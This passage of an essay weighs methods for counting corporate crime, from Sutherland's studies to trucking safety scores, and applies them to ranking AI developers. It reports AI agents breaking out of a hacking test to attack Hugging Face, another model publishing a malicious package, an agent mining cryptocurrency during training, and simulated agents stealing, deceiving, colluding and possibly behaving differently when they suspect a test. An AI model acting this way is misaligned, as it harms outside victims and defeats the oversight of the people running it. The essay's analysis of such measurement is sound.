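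The argument works best for the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies and price-fixing. Every violation of the act was a misdemeanour, but the government could either prosecute a company or ask a judge to order it to stop (an injunction), and victims could sue for three times their losses. Sutherland reasoned that the same violation was the basis for all three kinds of case, so a civil judge who found a violation had found a crime.

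The argument is weaker for the FTC. The commission could order a company to stop misleading customers. If the company ignored the order, the commission could ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignored the injunction could be in contempt of court. The penalty was therefore several steps away from the original act, but Sutherland still counted the commission's orders as findings of crime. He was stricter about patents, copyrights and trademarks, and discarded 74 rulings that didn't clearly show criminal behaviour. That left 473 of the 547 decisions.

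Paul Tappan, another American sociologist, replied in 1947 that only people whom a court has convicted are criminals. Newman, in *White-Collar Crime*, quotes his complaint that vague definitions are "a blight" because they let a judge, or even a sociologist, call anyone they consider "nefarious" a criminal. Tappan also objected that civil and administrative cases do not require deliberate intent or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

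Sutherland's answer on intent was rather weak. He pointed out that many states could imprison people for bigamy or passing bad cheques without proving intent, without presuming innocence, or without either. This shows that criminal law has exceptions, but not that every regulator's ruling is one of them. *The Sociological Origins of "White-Collar Crime"*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also criticises him for treating adverse decisions as convictions.

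But Tappan's rule makes the count depend on prosecutors' choices, which were uneven in Sutherland's day too. Sutherland looked at the antitrust cases that the Justice Department had started between 1890 and 1929 and won. Criminal prosecutions made up 27% of the cases against businesses and 71% of those against trade unions, although Congress had passed the law mainly out of fear of corporations. A conviction also does not always prove a guilty mind, as the food and drug cases against executives showed.

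Tappan seems right that the word "criminal" should require a conviction. Sutherland has the better method for comparing companies, provided the count lists convictions, civil judgments and regulators' orders separately. A reader who agrees with Tappan can then ignore the civil judgments and regulators' orders.

Even Sutherland's count, which critics thought used the word "crime" far too broadly, required an official decision. Neither man's method would count the Hugging Face attack against OpenAI.

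Sutherland's data also show how strongly a count can depend on enforcement. Of the 547 decisions, 63% dated from 1935 to 1943, although the companies had existed for about 40 years on average. That is about 38 decisions a year, up from six or seven a year before 1935. Sutherland thought the government had spent more on policing businessmen because they had lost prestige in the Depression. Congress had also passed a labour relations law in 1935 that created a new category of violation.

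### Two years of enforcement

The next large study covered a much shorter period, so changes in the law and in enforcement had less time to distort the results. Marshall Clinard, Peter Yeager and colleagues collected the actions that 24 federal agencies had taken against 582 large American companies in 1975 and 1976. The US Justice Department published the results in 1979. *Corporate Crime* (Young, 1981), a critique of the study, reports that the agencies took 1,553 actions and that 60% of the companies faced at least one.

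That is an average of 2.7 actions per company, but the average is misleading because a small group had far more than the rest. Of the 477 manufacturers in the sample, 38 (8%) accounted for 52% of the manufacturers' violations. The oil, car and drug industries had the worst records. Companies in these industries may have behaved worse, but they also had more rules to break and more inspectors checking on them. A drug company, unlike a maker of cardboard boxes, has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new product.

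Larger companies had more violations in total, so the researchers also divided violations by sales, a rough measure of exposure. Larger companies generally had no more violations per $100 million of sales than smaller ones. Sales would be an even rougher measure for AI developers, whose agents can do a lot of work in tests that earn no money.

Young wrongly calls the study's 1,553 enforcement actions "findings of guilty". They included cases that agencies had started but not finished. Since a specialist made this mistake in an academic journal, newspaper readers are unlikely to keep the difference in mind when they see a score in "felonies".

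Young is more convincing on the study's limits. The study could not show how many crimes companies actually commit, how well the government polices them, or whether corporate crime was rising. It also left out banks, insurers, transport companies and utilities.

His main complaint, the opposite of Tappan's, was that the researchers were too polite because they preferred words such as "violation" to "crime". As a Marxist, he also argued that businesses influence the law, so a count of illegal acts omits serious harms that lawmakers have left legal. His example was companies exporting dangerous contraceptives to poor countries. This argument has some merit for AI, since existing offences fit the conduct of agents so badly. But if researchers may count whatever they think should be illegal, they have the freedom that Tappan warned about, and two researchers with different politics would produce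 different rankings.

### Two databases of corporate penalties

Clinard's team had to assemble its records from agencies' files, law reports and newspapers. Two free databases now provide many such records for the United States.

Violation Tracker, which the non-profit Good Jobs First launched in 2015, lists penalties against companies since 2000. It includes regulators' fines, criminal penalties, settlements and some private class actions, generally where the company paid at least $5,000. Users can rank companies by number of penalties or total paid.

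Its most useful feature is that it links subsidiaries to their parent companies. Sutherland had described two subsidiaries that a search under the parent's name would have missed. One was a cooperative plant that still presented itself as a cooperative after a large meatpacker bought it. The other was a farm machinery company that still called itself independent and boasted of "fighting the trust" after a rival with a near-monopoly bought it.

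Violation Tracker generally assigns a subsidiary's penalties to its current parent company, even if the parent bought it after the offence, though it also records who owned the subsidiary when the penalty was announced. A company can therefore get a worse record by buying another company. This method is useful to an investor who wants to know what a group now owns, but less useful for judging how the group's managers behaved.

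For AI developers, a total for the parent company would also mix very different businesses. Google's record would include the $500 million it forfeited over pharmacy adverts in 2011, long before Gemini existed, while Anthropic has never had an advertising business. A comparison of their AI work would need to assign each case to a product and a date as well as a parent company.

The Corporate Prosecution Registry, a joint project of the law schools at Duke University and the University of Virginia, is much narrower. It covers only federal criminal cases against organisations, but it includes deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements as well as guilty pleas and trials. It can therefore include the Boeing and Google deals, which a count of convictions leaves out. The compilers gathered the cases from court records, press releases and information requests. Because the government publishes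 no complete list to check against, a company missing from the registry may still have been prosecuted.

Neither database can show how often companies break the law. A large total may come from one huge case or hundreds of small ones, so it helps that users can see both the amount of money and the number of entries.

The two databases would also rank companies differently because officials treat some offences as crimes far more often than others. Simpson reports figures from a project on federal cases involving large listed companies between 1996 and 2014.

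| Type of case | All cases | Criminal cases | Criminal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud and bribery | 2,824 | 469 | 16.6% |
| Environmental and anti-competitive offences | 7,988 | 42 | 0.5% |
| Total | 10,812 | 511 | 4.7% |

A case in the first group was about 30 times as likely to be criminal as one in the second, although prosecutors could have brought criminal charges for many offences in both. A persistent polluter could therefore have many entries in a database of penalties but few or none in a criminal registry.

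Convictions are also rare. According to Simpson, federal courts sentenced only 131 organisations in the 2017 fiscal year, down from a peak of 304 in 2000. Most were smaller companies, but another analysis that Simpson cites divided the convictions by the number of companies of each size and found that large companies were convicted at a higher rate.

### How the US government scores trucking companies

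American trucking companies, unlike AI developers, receive a government score based on millions of inspections. Since 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has used its Safety Measurement System to decide which truck and bus companies to warn or investigate. Inspectors stop vehicles at the roadside and record violations such as worn brakes or drivers working too many hours. The states also report crashes.

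The original system sorts these records into seven categories, including unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and crashes. Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, according to how closely the agency thinks it is linked to crashes. Recent events count for more. A violation or inspection has a time weight of 3 in its first six months, 2 in the next six and 1 in the second year, after which it drops out. For vehicle maintenance, the basic calculation is:

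measure = total of (severity × time weight) for all violations ÷ total of time weights for all inspections

Suppose a small company has had five inspections, two last month and three more than a year ago. Last month's inspections have a weight of 3 and the older ones a weight of 1, so the denominator is 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9. Inspectors found one violation of severity 6 last month and one of severity 3 in the older inspections. With the same weights, the numerator is 6 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 21. The measure is 21 ÷ 9, or about 2.3. The agency then compares the company with others that have had a similar number of inspections and gives it a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst.

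For unsafe driving, the agency divides by the number of vehicles, adjusted for how far they travel, instead of by inspections, because a company with a thousand trucks naturally gets more speeding tickets than one with five.

This design is far more careful than a plain count, but it is still less reliable for small companies, because a single inspector's decision can move a small company's measure from average to alarming. If last month's inspectors had found one more violation of severity 6, the small company's measure would have risen from 2.3 to 4.3. A company with exactly a hundred times as many inspections and violations would also start at 2.3, but the same additional violation would raise its measure only to about 2.4.

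In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this problem throughout the system. Most carriers have few vehicles and are rarely inspected, so the agency had too little information to compare them reliably. Most of the rules were also broken too rarely to establish a strong link with crashes. For 593 of the 754 regulations that the auditors examined, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation. As a result, the system flagged as high-risk many carriers that didn't later crash, and the agency may have missed chances to deal with carriers that did.

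FMCSA defended the system by pointing out that the companies it flagged had higher crash rates as a group. That can be true even if most flagged companies never have a crash. If flagged companies have crashes twice as often as the others, the score is useful for deciding where to send investigators, but much less useful to a customer who wants to know whether one particular company is dangerous.

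GAO recommended that the agency require more data before scoring a company. This would make the scores more reliable but leave many small companies without a score. In a ranking, no score is better than an unreliable one, but readers may mistake a missing score for a clean record if the table doesn't explain it.

In 2015, Congress ordered the agency to take freight companies' percentiles off its public website and commissioned a review from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The underlying inspection and crash records stayed public.

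The National Academies reported in 2017 that the general approach was sound but that many details, including the severity weights, lacked a good statistical basis. They advised the agency to try item response theory, a method for marking tests. Exam boards use it to work out from thousands of answers which questions best separate strong students from weak ones. The agency could use it to work out from its records which violations best reveal a company's overall approach to safety, and to estimate how uncertain each score was. The panel also wanted better data, particularly on miles driven and on drivers' pay and turnover.

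FMCSA tested the model and rejected it in 2023, partly because trucking companies would have found it hard to understand or check. In November 2024 the agency announced a simpler redesign. It replaces the ten severity weights with two, and groups similar violations so that several citations for the same fault do not inflate a score. Since 2020, companies have also been able to request a review of certain kinds of crash, such as another driver hitting a company's parked truck. If the reviewers decide that the company could not have prevented the crash, the crash no longer affects its score.

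### Half a million truckers and five AI developers

Some of these methods would work for AI developers with little change. Felony Bench would be fairer if it included a review of whether the developer could have prevented each incident, as FMCSA does for crashes, though the reviewer would have to be independent. A developer is less clearly blameless for an open internet connection at a contractor than a trucking company is for a car hitting its parked truck.

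Dropping old events would also let a tally improve. Two years is a sensible period for a trucking company but a long one in AI, where a developer may replace its leading model several times in that span. A six-month window would reflect current models better, but it would leave so few incidents that one bad week could decide the ranking.

The percentiles wouldn't carry over to Felony Bench, because FMCSA can compare a company with thousands of similar ones, whereas Felony Bench lists five developers. One of the five has to be the worst, even if all of them are excellent.

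It would also be very difficult to check whether an AI score predicts anything. GAO could compare trucking companies' scores with their later crashes because there were many thousands of companies and many crashes. Five AI developers would provide only five pairs of scores and outcomes. Even if the scores predicted nothing, the developer with the highest score in August would have a one in five chance of having the most incidents the following year, assuming each developer was equally likely to come out worst.

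The biggest difference is that evidence about AI developers depends mainly on their willingness to publish it, while evidence about trucking companies comes largely from roadside inspections. American inspectors carry out roughly three million of these a year, and a company cannot refuse one to avoid embarrassment. The records are still uneven, because states vary in how often they inspect and what they write down.

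Sutherland's study is closer to what the AI record can support. He wanted to show that large, respectable companies broke the law, not that Armour was worse than General Motors, so it hardly mattered whether a company had 14 decisions against it or 17. Similarly, by autumn 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. This is true whether one counts victims, episodes or servers.

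## What could be measured instead?

Nobody can directly observe how well a company respects the law. It has to be inferred from signs such as court records, just as a psychologist infers depression from a patient's answers to a questionnaire. Researchers call a hidden quality like this a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is meant to measure.

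School exams show how a measure can go wrong. A maths exam with no geometry covers too little of the subject. If it consists of long word problems, the marks also depend on reading speed. A researcher who doubts the exam can check whether pupils who do well on it also do well on other maths exams, whether the marks follow reading ability too closely, and whether they predict results in later courses. Consistent marking doesn't show that an exam is good, since two examiners could agree on every mark in a bad one.

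A measure of an AI developer's conduct might assess how well the company prevents its staff and AI systems from breaking the law. Felony Bench covers only part of this because it lists no offences by staff, and its scores also depend on how much each company discloses.

Many AI safety benchmarks have a similar problem because they measure a convenient substitute for harm, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. They also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. Such tests can miss behavior that few designers would anticipate, such as 1,200 agents setting up their own message board.

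### Five simulated towns

One alternative is to count crimes in a simulation, where researchers control the conditions. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes five towns of ten AI agents each, simulated for about 15 days. The towns had the same layout, jobs, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in the model behind the agents. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents' tools included commands to punch, intimidate and set fires.

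| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | What happened to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Ended after about 4 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising when the simulation stopped |

GPT-5 Mini's town had almost no crime, but its agents didn't take the actions they needed to survive. Ranked by crimes alone, the town would come second. An agent that does nothing useful can easily have a clean record, so a crime count needs to be reported with a measure of competence.

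Gemini's agents committed almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but Gemini's town lasted 15 days and Grok's only about 4, so both had roughly 46 crimes a day (683 ÷ 15 and 183 ÷ 4). Even in an experiment designed to give every model the same exposure, the exposure became unequal once agents started dying. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), a Fortune story, called Claude the safest and mentioned Grok's 180 crimes but not Gemini's much larger total.

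The counts come from a single run. Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern held but the numbers varied. It doesn't define what counted as one crime, and some of the banned behaviour, such as hoarding, is usually legal in a real town. Claude's agents also committed crimes in the mixed town, so even Claude's count of zero partly depended on which agents it lived with.

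### Models in criminal roles

Nobody asked the agents in these towns to break the rules, but *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models criminal roles and told them they were in a simulation. Its 40 tasks included robberies, kidnappings and prison breaks, in 11 settings such as a hospital and a ship. The model being tested directed a team of up to four criminals. A second model estimated how likely each action was to work, and the software picked the outcome at random using those odds. A third model updated the scene, including guards and police who could arrest the team.

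For four of the eight models, the typical estimate of an action's chance of at least partial success was more than 80%. Human volunteers completed 19 of the 40 tasks, with up to three people attempting each one. These figures measure how well a model can commit a crime when someone assigns it one. The researchers state that they didn't test whether models would commit crimes on their own.

The "over-harm" rate, the share of runs in which a model used more force or caused more damage than its task required, is more relevant to conduct than a crime count. A theft, for example, requires neither force nor damage. The models often used more violence than they needed to, although nobody had asked them to. Even this result is hard to interpret, because a model playing a gangster in what it knows is a simulation may be writing the scene it thinks the role calls for.

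Other benchmarks test whether chatbots give information that would help someone commit a crime, which is different from measuring an agent's own behaviour.

### Breaking the law at the office

Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, tests models in ordinary office jobs. Its tool, LARA, gives a model access to systems such as email, calendars and customer records, then assigns it a task that it can complete only by breaking European privacy law or the EU AI Act. In one scenario, an executive wants an assistant to book a dental appointment without revealing that it is an AI. Another AI plays the user and keeps pressuring the model, and three AI judges decide whether the model broke the law.

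Aithos ran ten scenarios on twelve models, for a total of more than 3,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best compliance rate, at 54%. *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus at 9% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 7%. The three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models tested, so each helped judge its own responses. This seems to have done little harm, because human experts agreed with 96.7% of the verdicts. Aithos (2026) reports that the experts spent more than 50 hours on the review.

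Every model failed every time in two scenarios, one about pressing a confused elderly customer to buy an upgrade and the other about assessing employees' emotional state from their messages. Results like these lower every model's score but can't help to rank the models. Lawyers might also dispute whether the second scenario was illegal, because the AI Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as faces and voices, and these were written messages.

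The bigger problem for a ranking of developers is that, as Aithos explains, the organisation that provides or deploys the agent is liable for its offences, not the company that supplies the underlying model. Aithos also warns that the rates don't predict how often agents break the law in real use. The simulated user was designed to wear the models down, and the models hadn't been explicitly told to obey the law.

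### Vending machines

Some experiments give agents a business to run. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), researchers at Harvard Business School asked agents to manage a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profit. The agents engaged in a "broad pattern" of misconduct that included lying, concealment and collusion.

Vending Times (2026) describes a contest in which newer models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi broke one.

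These figures do not measure crime. Breaking an agreement is usually a civil matter, and the models had been coordinating their prices, which can be a crime when human competitors do it. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Breaking an agreement to fix prices may have been more lawful than keeping it.

### What simulations leave out

Like ordinary benchmarks, these experiments are repeatable and give every model roughly the same situation. Researchers can see everything the agents do, and a company can't improve its score by disclosing less. Aithos publishes its transcripts, so readers can check its verdicts.

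But a model may suspect it is being tested. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Vending Times that it was unclear whether the models in the vending contest knew it was an experiment. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The incidents of 2026 make the second possibility serious. Claude Mythos 5, for example, mistook the real internet for a simulation when it published its malicious package.

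Simulations also don't measure the developer's conduct. They may show how readily a model breaks rules, but not whether its developer reads security alerts, checks a contractor's internet connection or stops a test that has gone wrong. People at OpenAI decided to resume testing on 7 July, and no experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol could have revealed that decision.

### Scorecards for companies

Scorecards measure the companies' own practices instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises, most of them from 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got one point for each question where its public documents showed it had done what it promised.

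OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, and the evidence stopped at the end of that year, so its low score may partly reflect a late start.

A company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it got the same zero as one that broke it. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, arguing that this was fairer because it let companies control their own scores. Excluding them seems reasonable in a study of whether companies can document what they promised, but would be a serious flaw in a measure of lawbreaking. None of the 30 questions concerns a charge, judgment or fine.

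SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage dangerous models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that the July 2025 edition used 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion that its framework didn't mention and 100% if its measures were exemplary. In a later round, overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. Because SaferAI rates what companies write in these documents, a conviction would have no obvious place in the score.

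### Grades from seven experts

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, and they could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

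This is the only one of the three scorecards that includes legal outcomes. A new indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", summarized each company's record for the experts, including lawsuits over suicides, Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI, and the settlement of five cases involving Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company. No formula turned these into points. If the experts had weighted everything equally, the indicator would have made up about 2% of the overall grade (one ninth of one sixth).

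Leaving this to the experts' judgement has some advantages. ROME, the Alibaba agent that Felpix left out, had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. The experts could consider the company's response as well as the incident, and gave Alibaba credit for having "properly addressed it". They could also ignore weak evidence, such as the cyberattacks listed in the entries for DeepSeek and Mistral, in which those companies were the victims.

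A formula that counted violations would have made Meta look thousands of times worse than any other company because of one verdict. In New Mexico, a jury decided that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were and had put children in danger. The penalties came to $375 million at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which means 75,000 violations. It is also unclear how much the verdict concerned AI, since Meta had asked the judge to keep chatbots out of the trial.

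The index has its own problems with validity. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true because it can't verify them. Its ratings of safety frameworks also use SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two scorecards about a framework is not independent confirmation.

The July edition covered evidence up to 3 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment, partly because it tested its models for a wider range of dangers. The attack began in a test of this kind. More testing can therefore improve a company's grade and create more opportunities for a break-in.

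The experts' comments were more useful than the grade. They noted that OpenAI had finished some external tests only after a period of broad internal use, which left the risks of that period largely unassessed. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was available only inside OpenAI.

### Do the measures agree?

If these scores all measured the same thing, they should rank companies in roughly the same order. But Felony Bench's August table ranked Anthropic and Google in the opposite order from the other measures.

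| Measure | Anthropic | Google | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony Bench, 21 August | 8 points | 0 points | Google |
| Simulated towns, Emergence AI | 0 crimes | 683 crimes | Anthropic |
| LARA, Aithos | 54% compliance | 10% compliance | Anthropic |
| Safety index, Future of Life Institute | 2.66 | 2.01 | Anthropic |

This doesn't prove that Felony Bench is wrong, since a company could have well-behaved models and good policies but careless testing. But disclosure probably explains some of the conflict. When Anthropic publishes more about its models and mistakes, the same report can earn it marks for transparency in the index and points on Felony Bench.

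### A public case record

A third approach is to publish a structured record of each incident without an overall score. The record could follow Yu and colleagues' advice on benchmarks, which is to keep severity and likelihood separate, tie failure rates to real exposure, and state clearly what a measure doesn't cover. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed explicitly stated which risks they covered.

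For each incident, editors would record what happened, who developed the model, who was operating it, and the harm to people, systems and data. They would describe the legal status in fixed terms, such as "under investigation" or "convicted", and name any element of the offence that is in doubt. To track disclosure, they would record separate dates for when the incident happened, when it was discovered and when it was made public. For Gemini's break-ins, these were May, late July and September.

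The record must also distinguish real events from simulations. *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, treats the end of Grok's simulated town as harm to communities, "even if virtual", although no real person was hurt.

An entry for the Hugging Face attack might look like this in early December 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Real. In July 2026, about 700 agents left a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face and used four accounts on other services |
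| Developer | OpenAI; about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype, the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Operator | OpenAI, in an internal test with reduced safeguards |
| Legal status | No known charges. Civil lawsuits by California and a non-profit; federal and state investigations. No public evidence that an employee intended the break-in |
| Severity | Commands run on 41 dataset workers; full control of at least one server; four private code repositories copied; five customer datasets accessed; repair cost unknown |
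| Exposure | Tens of thousands of agents launched; total hours unpublished |
| How found | Hugging Face detected the intruder; OpenAI had missed earlier warnings |
| Time to disclosure | Hugging Face published on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July |
| Remedy | Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials; OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem |
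| Known gaps | OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators could examine; AI agents did most of their analysis |

Most of these entries are narrow claims that someone can check, so the record has fewer validity problems than a total. Readers can also apply their own definition of a crime or compare how companies discovered their incidents.

The record would still miss incidents that nobody disclosed, and its editors would need to apply the same standards to every company. Two editors could test their consistency by completing the same entries independently and publishing how often they disagree.

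Recording where public information is missing can also be useful. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which records information about agent products in separate fields. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, and many of these gaps concerned safety. A single score would either leave out such gaps or count them as zeros.

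### Would anyone read it?

One objection is that a table with ten fields won't influence the public or the companies that buy AI. The Future of Life Institute designed its index to make companies comparable and put their reputations at stake, and the grades do attract attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported which company had come first, which had moved up or down, and which had failed. Journalists would find it much harder to turn a list of incidents into a story.

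It is less clear that this attention changes what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July index, and the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. But new laws were also pushing companies to publish these frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, although the institute was already grading the companies. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for the July one.

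Corporate buyers and newspaper readers also need different information. A hospital choosing an AI agent would learn more from an account of how a developer found and fixed its last three incidents than from a grade of C+. For the public, the editors could publish a few separate figures, such as the number of episodes with outside victims and the median number of days from discovery to disclosure.

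Journalists would probably still combine these figures into a ranking. With the full record available, others could at least check the calculation and see how the order changes if the figures are combined differently.
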